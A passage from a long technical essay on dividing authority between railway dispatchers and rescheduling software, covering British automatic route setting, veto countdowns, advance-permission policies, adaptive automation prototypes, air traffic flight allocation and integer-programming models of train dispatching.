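Control by re-planning depends on the dispatcher resolving conflicts as fast as they arise. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes two minutes to notice a conflict, choose a solution and edit the graph, and that one edit in three creates a new conflict elsewhere. Each original conflict then needs 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5 edits on average, or three minutes of work. The dispatcher can handle at most 20 original conflicts an hour, with no time for telephone calls. If 25 arise every hour, the backlog grows by five an hour.

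The automation meanwhile keeps following its existing plan. If the dispatcher never gets to the conflict between S and F, S leaves at 10:00 and F loses seven minutes behind it. The old order stays in force even though nobody has weighed the two trains against each other, so an overloaded dispatcher still determines the order of trains by not acting.

The Swedish trials do not show how close real dispatchers come to this limit, since the method was not tested in the big-city regions, where conflicts are likely to be most frequent. According to Joborn and Hammarberg, STEG could not handle those regions because of technical limits. A system for the whole country needed a modern architecture and better tools for handling infrastructure data.

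One remedy is to reduce the number of conflicts that reach the dispatcher. Studies in *The GMOC Model* indicate that trains keep to the plan more closely, and so cause fewer conflicts, when driver advisory systems tell drivers about the surrounding traffic. Planning further ahead also helps by spreading the work over a longer period. Both measures are more useful for ordinary lateness than for a blocked line, which suddenly produces many conflicts at once.

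Another option is to add dispatchers and give each a smaller control area. The eight Swedish control centres that Joborn and Hammarberg describe each had between 5 and 15 control areas. With smaller areas, more conflicts would cross a boundary between two dispatchers, who would have to agree on a solution. MULTI-STEG makes agreement easier by showing each dispatcher the other's plan.

Software could also draft the changes. According to the National Transport Library's database of Swedish transport research, the rail administration set up a cooperation around 2009 between the STEG project and a project on optimisation methods for suggesting how to reschedule trains. A suggestion could appear as a set of new lines on the graph, and the automation would carry it out once the dispatcher approved. This would combine the approaches of ADA-PMB and STEG, and the advice would be carried out without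 a telephone call.

In the invented example, if approving a suggestion took 20 seconds instead of two minutes, the limit would rise from 20 original conflicts an hour to 120. But the dispatcher would have only 20 seconds on each suggestion to think of anything missing from the data, such as a driver who is needed on another train.

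## The system acts unless the dispatcher intervenes

If a dispatcher has only 20 seconds to approve each suggestion, the approval may add little to the decision. A railway can instead let the software carry out its solution unless the dispatcher stops it. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this starts at level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto the solution before it takes effect.

The main argument for this arrangement is that some decisions cannot wait for approval. *Requirements Specification for Automated Decisions and Decision Support for Traffic Management optimisation* (Tahamtan, 2023) sets out what European railways and suppliers want from such systems. It argues that dispatchers sometimes have so little time to resolve a conflict that they struggle to respond.

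The Thameslink line through central London has conflicts of this kind. At peak capacity, a train runs every two and a half minutes. Northbound trains merge at Blackfriars from either London Bridge, four minutes away, or Elephant & Castle, three minutes away. If a train stands too long at Elephant & Castle, the signaller has about three minutes to let the next London Bridge train go first. Modern Railways' *Meanwhile, should we rename ARS?* explained in about 2018 that the line's new traffic management system would detect the problem but could not change the plan for the five minutes ahead, so the signaller would have to notice the long stop and change the order by hand. Signallers were setting every route there manually at the time, so people could evidently do the work, but a recommendation that took more than three minutes to read, approve and carry out would have come too late.

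Waiting for approval can also cause delay. If the dispatcher agrees that F should overtake S but is on the telephone until after 10:00, the railway loses the saving of 1,400 passenger-minutes.

One person could also oversee a larger area. In the FP1 MOTIONAL posters, ÖBB presents its prototype as a way to move dispatchers "from active control to passive supervision" of larger and more complex networks. In the earlier illustration, a dispatcher could re-plan 20 conflicts an hour by hand. If the software resolved nine in ten conflicts acceptably, the same dispatcher could cover an area with 200 an hour. This assumes that the dispatcher can identify the 20 that need re-planning without spending time on the other 180.

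### Automatic route setting in Britain

British signallers have worked with software of this kind for decades. British Rail's research division designed automatic route setting (ARS) for the electronic control centres that appeared in the late 1980s. By 1999, several sites had such centres, and part of the Waterloo area in London also had ARS, according to Network Rail's *ARS Specification of Timing Rules* (1999).

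ARS still covers only parts of the network, but these include some very busy lines. Staff at Didcot call the Great Western main line an "ARS railway" under normal conditions, according to Modern Railways' *Traffic Management does the clever stuff*. The control centre at Liverpool Street in London also uses ARS. Siemens switched on its own route-setting software for the line between Preston and Blackpool in 2018. Three Bridges, which controls the Thameslink junction at Blackfriars, received ARS in December 2022, according to Rail UK's *Better together… collaboration keeps the wheels turning… signalling success*. Railway Gazette reported that Network Rail expected it to reduce signallers' workload and possible errors.

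The software starts from the day's timetable, which Network Rail loads the night before, and requests routes as trains approach. When trains are late, it chooses their order at each point of conflict to minimise total train delay. In complex areas, it can send a train by another route if the railway has approved that route in advance. It can also run contingency plans when part of the track is out of use.

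If ARS weighted every train's delay equally, it would send S first, even when the signaller would have sent F first for the sake of its passengers. When the software acts by default, its objective therefore determines the outcome in any case the signaller does not notice.

Engineers have disagreed about how much ARS decides. In 2013, a past president of the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers wrote that it could set routes according to the timetable but do little more. Engineers who had helped develop it objected strongly. Evidence to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove collision, near Paddington, suggests they were at least partly right. The inquiry heard that ARS could make drivers' work difficult at Paddington because its choice of routes was so ingenious. Even when the interlocking ensures that a route is safe, the route can disconcert a driver who expected another one.

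The main tasks that ARS does not handle are shunting and permissive working, in which a train enters a platform that another train already occupies (Open Rail Data Wiki, *Route setting*). ARS also depends on the timetable it receives each night, which regularly contains plans that trains cannot carry out. Traffic management software at Didcot and Three Bridges helps staff find and correct these errors.

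That software, called Luminate, also lets staff at Didcot re-plan services during the day. It passes the new plan to ARS, which corrects minor problems by itself. If Luminate shuts down, ARS continues with the latest timetable. The arrangement resembles Swedish control by re-planning, except that the software executing the plan may also change the order of trains.

### Overruling automatic route setting

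*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes three ways signallers can overrule ARS. They can switch it off completely, which they rarely do except in extreme disruption. They can also switch it off for one section of track, or set a route before ARS does. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

Suppose a signaller wants F to go first. At 9:59, the screen doesn't show whether ARS is about to release S. The signaller can hold S back by switching ARS off for the section where S is standing, but must do this before knowing what ARS would decide, and must then remember to let S go once F has passed.

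Balfe and her colleagues watched 21 experienced signallers at four centres, in 24 sessions of 90 minutes. Traffic was normal or nearly normal in most sessions, and only one signaller chose to work without ARS. On average, signallers spent 9 per cent of their time intervening, with a range from 1 to 19 per cent. A typical intervention took about 8 seconds, which implies roughly 60 per session, or one every minute and a half. Some of these were probably for tasks that ARS does not perform. Even so, these signallers intervened routinely in good conditions. They agreed that ARS performed well in normal running but rated it poorly in disruption.

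An intervention can also create more work later. Malcolmffc, an anonymous contributor to a British rail forum, writes that the original ARS could not move a train from its booked platform. If a signaller overrode it, the train left ARS control and the signaller had to set its routes by hand for the rest of its schedule. Luminate reportedly removes this requirement. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but a busy signaller has a reason to accept a doubtful decision if overriding it means routing the train by hand from then on.

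London Underground had trouble with a related system that evens out the gaps between trains by making many small changes at once. An engineer from Transport for London told a conference in 2018 that people could hardly understand what it was doing. The first attempt, on the Jubilee line, went badly because operators disliked seeing trains held for no apparent reason. A second attempt, on the Central line, had problems with testing and staff acceptance, but the system works on the Victoria line. Holding S at a platform for an express that is still three minutes away could look just as unreasonable to a signaller who sees only the station.

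### ÖBB's countdown

Unlike ARS, ÖBB's prototype shows the dispatcher what is about to happen. When it detects a conflict, it puts a pin on a map of the railway. Selecting the pin brings up the details and a countdown. If the dispatcher does nothing, the software carries out its solution when the countdown ends.

A dispatcher who wants to decide can switch to the manual mode described earlier, which pauses the automation. The dispatcher can then compare the alternatives and confirm one with two clicks.

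The algorithm combines several search methods. One of them, safe interval path planning, works out the periods when each piece of track is free and looks for a path through them. If F's path is already in the plan, S can use the stretch ahead only by leaving before 9:56 or from 10:05 onwards. Since S is not ready until 10:00, the search can go straight to 10:05 without testing every second in between. Another method, large neighbourhood search, removes part of an existing plan and rebuilds it to see whether the result improves. For example, it could remove both trains, put S back first and compare the new plan with the old one.

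In simulated scenarios with up to 79 trains, the prototype found solutions in under 10 seconds, and the required limit was 120 seconds. These results do not measure whether dispatchers notice the pins, understand the solutions or stop the bad ones in time.

A fast calculation still matters to the dispatcher because the time it saves can go to the countdown. If the software detects the conflict between S and F at 9:57 and needs 10 seconds, up to 2 minutes and 50 seconds remain before S is due to leave. If it needed the full 120 seconds, only one minute would remain.

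Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, describes what appears to be the same prototype in *Automated and Cross-Border Rail Traffic Management* and compares it to an aircraft's autopilot. The match is uncertain because the page does not name ÖBB and lists reinforcement learning as a method, while ÖBB's poster does not. Europe's Rail says the prototype is ready for testing and will become part of a larger demonstrator from 2027, for trials under real operating conditions.

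### What silence means

A countdown can expire without a veto because the dispatcher agreed with the solution, missed the pin, or was still reading. If the log records only "no veto", all three cases look like consent. The log would be more useful if it also recorded whether the dispatcher had opened the conflict and for how long.

The effect of silence depends on the default. The table compares a recommendation with a countdown when the software predicts that F will arrive at 10:03 but receives no news of further delay.

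| Actual arrival of F | Silence after a recommendation: S leaves at 10:00 | Silence during a countdown: S waits for F |
|---|---|---|
| 10:03 | 4,200 passenger-minutes | 2,800 passenger-minutes |
| 10:05 | 4,200 passenger-minutes | 4,400 passenger-minutes |
| 10:10 | 6,000 passenger-minutes | 8,400 passenger-minutes |

If the forecast is right, the countdown saves 1,400 passenger-minutes without any work from the dispatcher. If the forecast is off by two minutes, the countdown adds only 200, because the two orders are then almost equally good. If it is off by seven minutes, the countdown adds 2,400. If F arrived at either 10:03 or 10:10, the countdown would be the better default on average as long as F arrived at 10:10 in fewer than about 37 per cent of cases. This is a strong argument for letting the software act when the dispatcher is too busy to look at every conflict.

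Whether the dispatcher can correct a mistake after the countdown ends depends on the action. Once S has left, nobody can usefully put F in front of it. A decision to hold S can be reversed, but reversing it saves less with each minute that passes. Suppose F will arrive at 10:05 and the dispatcher releases S *d* minutes after 10:00. The total delay is then 4,200 + 800*d* passenger-minutes, against 4,400 for continuing to wait, so releasing S reduces the delay only in the first 15 seconds. If F will not arrive until 10:10, releasing S reduces the delay until just after 10:05. A late veto can therefore limit the damage from a large error but is usually not worthwhile for a small one.

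### How long the window must be

Tahamtan's requirements let each railway choose a veto time between zero seconds and a few minutes. The software waits until that time expires or someone accepts or overrules its decision. Under these requirements, a system is *automatic* if it allows this delay and *fully automatic* if it acts at once and people can only supervise. If the veto time is zero, therefore, no one can veto a decision, even if the screen still has a button for it.

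The requirements call for automatic action because a person may have too little time to respond, but a veto is useful only if a person has that time. A railway can have both prompt automatic action and a useful veto only if the software detects the conflict early enough for the veto period to end before the action is due. Otherwise, trains have to wait for the veto period to end instead of for approval.

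A veto is a real choice if the dispatcher can find out something that might change the decision. For S and F, suppose it takes 10 seconds to notice the pin, 20 seconds to read the solution and 5 seconds to stop it. The dispatcher may also need to telephone someone about F's door fault. Calls in the sessions that Balfe and colleagues observed lasted 28 seconds on average. The total is 63 seconds, which fits easily into a window of 2 minutes and 50 seconds but not into a one-minute window.

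Several conflicts at once make this much harder. If three countdowns of 2 minutes and 50 seconds start together and each solution takes 63 seconds to check, the third countdown expires before the dispatcher has finished. The requirements call for a demonstrator that handles at least 50 conflicts in parallel. Even at 20 seconds each, with no telephone calls, reading 50 solutions would take almost 17 minutes, so most countdowns would expire before the dispatcher had read the solution.

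A longer window helps with short bursts of conflicts, but not when conflicts keep arriving faster than the dispatcher can read them, because unread countdowns then pile up. A longer window also has to start earlier, when the forecast is less reliable. If the forecast changes during the countdown and the software finds a different solution, the countdown should restart to give the dispatcher time to consider it. But restarting uses up more of the time before S is due to leave.

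Tahamtan also allows the veto time to vary by location. The document suggests that the forecast period might be very short at a busy junction and much longer on single track. If railways set veto times in the same way, dispatchers will have the least time to object where conflicts are most frequent.

Pausing gives the dispatcher more time to think, but the trains keep moving, so the railway needs a rule for what happens if the conflict between S and F is still paused at 10:00. If S leaves as planned, that in effect settles the order, with S first. If S waits, the solution the dispatcher wanted to question has already started to take effect. Before the dispatcher presses the pause button, the screen should show which of these will happen.

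### Permission given in advance

Where a veto is impractical, people can still decide beforehand which actions the software may take alone. The Portuguese software company SISCOG has built a crew rescheduling assistant this way with the Dutch train company NS. According to SISCOG's *FP1 MOTIONAL*, the assistant detects a disruption, finds a recovery plan and changes staff duties without human intervention, under conditions that a policy defines in advance. SISCOG showed a preliminary version at the InnoTrans trade fair in 2024 but gives no results.

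The assistant handles the crew conflicts that ADA-PMB leaves out. A cautious policy might let the software swap two drivers if both know their new routes and still finish work on time, but require a person's approval if a driver would lose a break. Such limits matter especially for crews because the interlocking, which rejects unsafe routes, cannot reject an unsuitable duty.

ARS already works partly this way, since the railway decides beforehand where ARS may re-route trains. Tahamtan's requirements also let railways choose which kinds of decision the software may make alone, and set a threshold that the predicted effect of a deviation must exceed before the software acts.

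For S and F, a policy might let the software change the order if doing so saves at least 1,000 passenger-minutes and holds no train for more than six minutes. In the original example, letting F overtake saves 1,400 passenger-minutes and holds S for five minutes, so the software acts. If a third train would have to wait on the single track, the saving falls to 600 and the software leaves the decision to the dispatcher. It also does so if new data show that F will not arrive until 10:05, because the change would then save nothing and hold S for seven minutes.

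The policy directs the dispatcher's attention to cases near or beyond its limits, and nobody has to watch a countdown for the rest. But the software can apply the policy's conditions only to the data it has. If those data don't include the door fault, it will treat the case as routine and hold S without the dispatcher's approval. The people who wrote the policy could have foreseen that some faults would be reported late, but only someone on duty that morning could know about this one.

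A policy that checks each action separately can also allow a bad overall result. If S waits five minutes at each of three successive stations to let a faster train pass, every hold is within the six-minute limit, yet S ends up fifteen minutes late. With a limit on the total time it may hold one train, the software would refer the second hold to the dispatcher while there was still time to prevent the third.

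## The division changes with the situation

A policy written in advance gives the software the same permissions when forty trains are late as when two are. With two late trains, the dispatcher has time to think about each conflict and telephone a driver about a fault, but with forty, the dispatcher may have only seconds. One view is therefore that no fixed split is right and that authority should move between the dispatcher and the software as conditions change. Proposals based on this view differ mainly in the rule for moving it.

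### Automation for the busiest periods

A prototype from the Spanish supplier INDRA, shown in the FP1 MOTIONAL posters, resolves conflicts automatically while there are many of them and returns to manual work once traffic is stable. INDRA tested it in a virtual laboratory with Estonian Railways' network data and real timetable for the line from Tallinn to Paldiski. A dispatcher's changes to the plan created conflicts, and the software resolved them until the forecast was stable. INDRA prefers manual work after that because experienced dispatchers have a wider range of solutions than the software does.

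This means accepting a narrower set of solutions when nobody would otherwise resolve the conflict in time. In the earlier illustration, a dispatcher could re-plan at most 20 conflicts an hour by hand. If the software took over whenever the forecast went above 20, no backlog would build up, and a dispatcher would still judge every conflict the rest of the time.

INDRA concludes that the function reduces the dispatcher's workload, but it gives no workload measurements. The conflicts in the test also came from changes that a dispatcher had chosen to make, which is an easier test than a broken-down train or a blocked line.

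Mermec's prototype has two modes. In the semi-automatic mode, the dispatcher approves each solution, and the software acts alone only in an emergency. In the fully automatic mode, the software detects and resolves conflicts without human intervention. The Italian infrastructure manager, RFI, evaluated the prototype. According to Mermec, the evaluation showed that the workflow was intuitive, that the solutions consistently respected operational constraints, and that expert operators accepted the system. Mermec also reports a lower workload, but again gives no figures.

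Mermec does not define "emergency", and how much the software decides depends on the definition. If an emergency is a conflict that is seconds away and still unresolved, the software makes a few urgent decisions and leaves the rest to staff. If it is a major incident, the software takes over a whole area just when staff have the most to decide.

Either way, both prototypes give the machine the busiest moments. So, in effect, does ÖBB's countdown, since a busy dispatcher lets more countdowns expire.

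### Busy traffic and unusual traffic

But the busiest moments often follow an unusual event, when the software's model is least reliable. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues list cascading events and edge cases among the features of railways, power grids and air traffic that expose the limits of current AI methods. A model built on data from ordinary days may have the wrong running times for trains moving slowly past a damaged overhead line, and its figure for the length of the repair is also a guess.

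INDRA's reason for returning to manual work, that dispatchers know a wider range of solutions, adds to the difficulty. That range is probably most valuable in a disruption, when someone may have to arrange buses or ask a crew to stay on, but under INDRA's rule dispatchers use it mostly when traffic is calm.

The number of conflicts does not always show how unusual a disruption is. A train that leaves a terminus ten minutes late in the morning peak might cause thirty familiar conflicts. A derailed wagon at three in the morning might cause only two, neither of which resembles anything in the software's records. A rule based on the number of conflicts would sensibly assign the first case to the software and the second to the dispatcher. But if a storm closes a main line in the peak, the same rule would assign the case to the software because there are many conflicts, even though the software's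 model fits the situation poorly.

For such cases, the railway could withdraw some of the software's permissions regardless of how many conflicts there are. A closed track could trigger this, as could a run of bad forecasts. If predicted arrival times are normally off by 30 seconds but have been off by four minutes for the last quarter of an hour, something has happened that the model does not include. The software could still hold trains at platforms and keep them out of the blocked stretch while people work out a new service.

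The rule also needs separate thresholds for taking over and handing back, far enough apart that control doesn't keep switching. If the software took over at ten open conflicts and handed back at nine, resolving one conflict would return the other nine to the dispatcher, and the next new conflict would put the software back in control. Handing back at three would prevent this. INDRA's condition that traffic must be stable may have a similar effect.

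Handing control back to the dispatcher also takes time, because the dispatcher has to understand the plan the software made. If the software has made 15 changes and each takes 20 seconds to understand, the dispatcher needs five minutes to catch up, and new conflicts may arise in the meantime.

Either the dispatcher or the software can switch the automation on and off. A dispatcher who has to turn it on may be too busy to do so, or may forget to turn it off. If the software switches itself on, a dispatcher who misses the change may start working on a conflict that the software is already resolving. It is worse if the dispatcher doesn't notice the software handing back control, because then nobody is dealing with the conflict.

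### AI4REALNET's three arrangements

The largest research effort on this question is AI4REALNET, a European project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027. It covers power grids, railways and air traffic control, and its railway members include Deutsche Bahn and SBB, the Swiss federal railway. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes three levels of AI control. At the lowest level, people keep full control and AI supports them. At the middle level, called co-learning, people and AI learn from each other as they make decisions together. At the highest level, AI has full control under human supervision.

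Mussi and colleagues describe two railway uses. One is a highly automated system that monitors trains and tracks, detects problems, decides what to do and does it. A supervisor reviews its performance and adjusts settings such as the priorities between trains or the delay that triggers a new calculation. In the case of S and F, the supervisor would set the weights rather than choose which train goes first. Raising the weight of a fast train from 1.2 to 1.3 times that of a slow one would reverse the order of these two trains, and of every similar pair until someone changed the setting back. The supervisor therefore has more influence than a dispatcher who decides one conflict at a time, but is less able to foresee each result.

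The other use is joint decision-making. The software can help the dispatcher explore alternatives, or it can check a solution the dispatcher proposes. If the dispatcher suggested letting F overtake S, the software might show that a third train would then have to wait four minutes on the single track. This check reverses the roles in ADA-PMB. The dispatcher can also check the software's solutions against information the software lacks.

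According to CORDIS, the project has also defined a role for a human "director", who supervises software agents as they negotiate. Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked with Mussi, suggest how this could work in *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland*. In their method, trains negotiate reservations for the track a short time ahead, and fixed rules settle competing claims. Dispatchers can inspect the reasons for each local decision and adjust the rules' parameters within set limits, and the system records the changes.

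One of the rules addresses repeated holds, like those of S at three successive stations. It prevents what programmers call starvation, in which one party waits indefinitely because others keep going first. When Ließner and colleagues varied the rule's strength, they found a steady trade-off between fairness and efficiency, with stronger protection reducing efficiency.

They tested the method in Flatland, an open-source simulator in which trains move from cell to cell in fixed time steps. The baseline version ended in deadlock in all five scenarios and got no trains through in four of them. With negotiation, every train got through. On the four hard scenarios, settling claims in order of arrival finished the traffic sooner than a more elaborate ranking and was just as robust. The reservations and the protection against starvation therefore seem to account for most of the improvement.

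The baseline failed everywhere, so it was easy to beat, and the test does not show how the method compares with a dispatcher. Ließner and colleagues state that the test included no real signalling, timetable constraints or user studies. They also did not isolate which part of the dispatcher's steering layer made a difference, so the value of having a director is still unknown.

*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026), another Flatland study, separates the decision about when trains depart from the search for their routes. Its software does both, but the separation suggests another job for a director, who could control departures into a crowded area and leave routing to the software. The director would admit fewer trains than the software could find room for, but would have a simple way to stop the problem from growing.

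Someone has to design how the system changes between arrangements. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes eight functions of a decision system, including one that selects the mode of interaction and one that monitors the AI's behaviour for anomalies. Connecting these two would let a railway withdraw authority from the software when it starts behaving oddly, even if traffic is light. The paper's case study is a power grid, so the conditions for changing mode on a railway still have to be worked out.

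The right arrangement may also depend on who is on duty. For *Up-skilling human expertise with AI*, Zinsli, Hamouche and Wäfler held five two-hour interviews about a dispatching scenario. They concluded that experts first try to understand a situation and benefit more from counterarguments than from advice, while novices need help finding procedures and examples from past cases. An agent might therefore show an expert who wants to let F overtake the strongest reason for sending S first, and show a novice how colleagues handled similar trains. Five interviews can suggest this difference but are too few to base a control-room design on, and Zinsli and colleagues call for tests in more scenarios.

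For trials with dispatchers, AI4REALNET had prepared 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring workload and trust by September 2025. The only user-experience evaluation among the publications in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* is of a tool for power grids, and no equivalent for dispatchers had appeared there by May 2026. In terms of their effect on people, the project's railway arrangements are therefore still proposals.

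### Using the forecast's uncertainty

Authority could also depend on the software's level of confidence in its actions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design for power grids in which the software raises an alarm when confidence is low, early enough for the operator to get involved. AI4REALNET is working on ways to estimate such uncertainty. One of them, conformal prediction, turns a forecast into a range that should contain the true value a chosen share of the time, such as 90 per cent.

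The passengers lose less if F goes first, provided that F arrives before about 10:04:45. If F arrives later, it is better to send S first. If the predicted range for F is 10:02 to 10:04, it is better to send F first at any arrival time in that range, and the software can act. If the range is 10:03 to 10:06, the better order depends on when F arrives. The software could then refer the conflict to the dispatcher, who can telephone the driver and may learn about the door fault.

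The software should also show the dispatcher how long they can wait before deciding. Mussi and colleagues describe how grid operators use a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If holding S requires a one-minute telephone call, the last time to decide is 9:59. If the dispatcher has nothing else to do at 9:59, waiting until then has no disadvantage and gives them a better forecast than they would have at 9:57.

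This rule identifies uncertain cases more directly than a count of conflicts does, but the objection about unusual disruptions still partly applies. Conformal prediction normally achieves its stated accuracy only if new cases resemble the ones used to calibrate it. On the morning of the storm they do not, so the software may report a narrow range that is wrong when the dispatcher most needs a warning.

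### Dividing by train instead of by function

Air traffic researchers at Delft have studied another way to divide the work, in which either the controller or the software handles each flight entirely. De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, contrasts this with automating one function after another for all flights. De Rooij argues that automating by function leads to well-known problems such as lost awareness, sudden workload peaks, fading skills and boredom. If the software takes whole flights, it doesn't share authority over any flight with the controller, and controllers keep practising on the flights they still handle.

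Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles flights above 24,500 feet over the Benelux countries and part of Germany, is developing a system of this kind. Software would handle routine flights, and controllers would handle complex ones. To relieve controllers much, the routine flights must still involve some work. De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, point out that delegating flights that need no action brings little relief, because controllers hardly attend to them anyway.

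De Rooij tested the idea in simulations with Maastricht controllers. In the first experiment, controllers could delegate any flight and mostly ignored the software's suggestions. Most rejected a division by area, with the software running one sector and the controller another, and preferred to allocate flights according to how the flights interacted. In a later experiment, controllers rated the complexity of a single flight added to a snapshot of real traffic. Their ratings differed, but they reliably picked out the simplest and the most complex flights, so one allocation scheme might suit everyone. The last and most realistic experiment compared allocation by interaction with a simpler scheme based on traffic flows. Controllers preferred allocation by interaction, which was also slightly more efficient.

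The main difficulty is a mixed conflict, which is between a flight the controller directs and one the software directs. De Rooij and colleagues consider several ways to resolve it. The controller can solve it by hand or delegate the other flight too. The software can propose a solution and carry it out either once the controller approves or unless the controller objects. It can also steer its own flights around the controller's, which saves work but may produce a worse solution because it can steer only one of the two aircraft. In an earlier simulation with six controllers, participants seemed to pay less attention to flights they had delegated, so a mixed conflict might surprise them.

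On a railway, the last option would make the order of trains depend on who ran them. Suppose the dispatcher runs S, the software runs F, and the software may move only its own train. It cannot hold S, so S leaves at 10:00 and F follows. If the software runs S and the dispatcher runs F, with everything else the same, the software holds S for F and saves 1,400 passenger-minutes. An aircraft can often climb or turn to avoid another one, but F cannot get past S until the next passing place.

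Mixed conflicts, between one of the software's trains and one of the dispatcher's, would also be common. If the software runs 70 per cent of the trains, chosen at random, and any two trains are equally likely to conflict, 49 per cent of conflicts are between two of the software's trains, 9 per cent are between two of the dispatcher's, and 42 per cent are mixed. The dispatcher runs 30 per cent of the trains but is involved in 51 per cent of the conflicts.

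Allocating trains by how they interact would reduce that share. The software could take all the trains on a branch line with its own tracks, while the dispatcher kept those that pass through the main junction. This looks like the division by area that most of the Maastricht controllers rejected, but it may suit railways better because trains on separate lines can meet only where those lines join.

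The groups would change with the situation, however. A freight train that is simple to handle at night becomes harder to handle if it runs two hours late into the morning peak. In the Maastricht concept, controllers can take back any flight at any time. But a dispatcher who took back only the freight train would create mixed conflicts with all the trains around it, so it would be better to take back all the trains that interact with it too, before the conflict is close.

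De Rooij also concludes that the automation must be able to give the same instructions as the controller and work with the same agreements between sectors. The same would apply on a railway. If the dispatcher can send a train to another platform and the software can only hold trains, the dispatcher's trains will be easier to move, and the dispatcher may have to resolve a mixed conflict for that reason alone.

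### When a review is worth the wait

Whatever the rule, the aim is to spend the dispatcher's attention where it does some good. The following test is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published formula. The software has a solution ready, and the railway can let it act at once or have the dispatcher review it first. Review pays if

*p·c·C* > (1 − *p*)*·f·D* + *w*

where:

- *p* is the chance that the software is wrong;
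- *c* is the share of its errors that the dispatcher catches;
- *C* is the cost of an error;
- *f* is the share of good decisions that the dispatcher wrongly overturns;
- *D* is the cost of overturning a good decision;
- *w* is the cost of waiting for the review.

The left side is the average delay that the review prevents, and the right side is the average delay that it causes. Suppose the dispatcher catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of good decisions. An uncaught error adds 20 train-minutes of delay, overturning a good decision adds 10, and waiting for the review adds 0.5. If the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the review prevents 1.2 train-minutes of delay and causes 0.95, so it reduces delay overall. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the review prevents 0.6 and causes 0.975, so it increases delay overall. The two sides are equal when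 the software is wrong in 8 per cent of cases.

The table keeps *f* and *D* the same and changes the other values to represent different conditions.

| Situation | *p* | *c* | *C* | *w* | Delay prevented | Delay caused | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, familiar | 0.05 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.975 | No |
| Busy, familiar | 0.05 | 0.3 | 20 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.475 | No |
| Busy, unusual | 0.30 | 0.3 | 40 | 2 | 3.6 | 2.35 | Yes |
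| Busy, unusual, dispatcher overloaded | 0.30 | 0.1 | 40 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.35 | No |

The situations in the two middle rows may have the same number of conflicts, so a rule based on that number would treat them alike, even though review is worthwhile in only one. To tell them apart, the railway needs to estimate *p* for each kind of situation, which it could do by recording how the software's past decisions turned out. It also needs a realistic value for *c*, which has to come from measuring how often dispatchers detect errors.

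In the last row, the software is wrong in three cases out of ten, yet review by this dispatcher adds more delay than it prevents. Letting the software act alone is better, but its errors still cause an average of 12 train-minutes of delay per decision. If a second dispatcher took charge of half the area and the share of errors caught rose to 60 per cent, review would prevent 7.2 train-minutes of delay per decision and cause 2.35. In those conditions, adding a dispatcher would do more good than shifting authority to either the current dispatcher or the software.

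## Do algorithms reschedule better than dispatchers?

Whether a dispatcher's review is worth the wait depends on how often the software is wrong. Most rescheduling programs use either mathematical optimisation, which searches for the best plan each time, or reinforcement learning, which is trained in a simulator beforehand. Developers report large improvements with both, but have mostly measured them against the original timetable, a simple rule or another algorithm. Only a few studies have compared a program with a working dispatcher.

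### The core optimisation model

An optimisation program chooses a time for every event, such as a train entering a section of track. Lamorgese, Mannino and Piacentini set out the usual model in *Integer Programming Techniques for Train Dispatching in Mass Transit and Main Line*. A train needs a minimum time to run through each section. Where two trains share a section, one must leave before the other enters, and a yes-or-no variable records which goes first. The program usually minimises the total delay, weighted by the importance of each train.

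For trains S and F, let *t* be the time a train starts on the shared stretch and *a* the time it arrives, both in minutes after 10:00. The program minimises

*w*(S)·(*a*(S) − 12) + *w*(F)·(*a*(F) − 7)

under these constraints:

- *t*(S) ≥ 0 and *t*(F) ≥ 3, because neither train can start earlier;
- *a*(S) ≥ *t*(S) + 12 and *a*(F) ≥ *t*(F) + 7, the running times;
- *t*(S) ≥ *t*(F) + 2 − *M*(1 − *y*), which makes S start two minutes after F if F goes first;
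- *a*(F) ≥ *a*(S) + 2 − *My*, which makes F arrive two minutes after S if S goes first.

The variable *y* is 1 if F goes first and 0 if S does. *M* is a large number, say 60, that switches off the gap that does not apply. With passenger numbers as weights, the weighted total is 2,800 passenger-minutes if F goes first and 4,200 if S does, as in the original example.

To avoid trying every combination of orders, a solver first lets *y* take fractional values. At *y* = 0.5, *M* removes both gap requirements, so each train runs as if the other were not there. This gives a lower bound of 1,800 passenger-minutes, while the true minimum is 2,800. Lamorgese and colleagues note that models of this kind tend to give weak bounds. The solver then has to calculate the result for *y* = 0 and for *y* = 1. This is trivial for one pair of trains, but ten trains that share one section form 45 pairs and can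 run in more than 3.6 million orders.

Another version of the model divides time into short periods and gives each event a yes-or-no variable for every period in which it could happen. Its bounds are better, but it grows quickly, since a two-hour plan with ten-second periods needs 720 variables for every event.

Trains keep moving during and after the calculation, so the program has to recalculate the plan from their new positions. Staff or software carry out only the part of each plan due before the next one arrives. *Improvement of real-time traffic management by using optimization tools* describes a test of this method, called a rolling horizon, on traffic at the Gonesse junction in France. The program had a time limit for each calculation and returned the best plan it had found by then.

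### Finding a plan in seconds

According to Lamorgese and colleagues, a standard solver given the whole model often fails to find even a workable plan in time. Their program therefore splits the problem, first planning the trains between stations and then checking whether each station can handle the resulting arrivals and departures. If a station cannot, the program adds a constraint that rules out that plan and tries again. It also ignores the order of two trains until a draft plan puts them in conflict.

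This leaves the program far fewer conflicts to resolve. In an average case on an Italian line between 4 and 8 in the morning on one day in January 2013, the program had to resolve only 154 of 13,777 potential conflicts and needed about four seconds.

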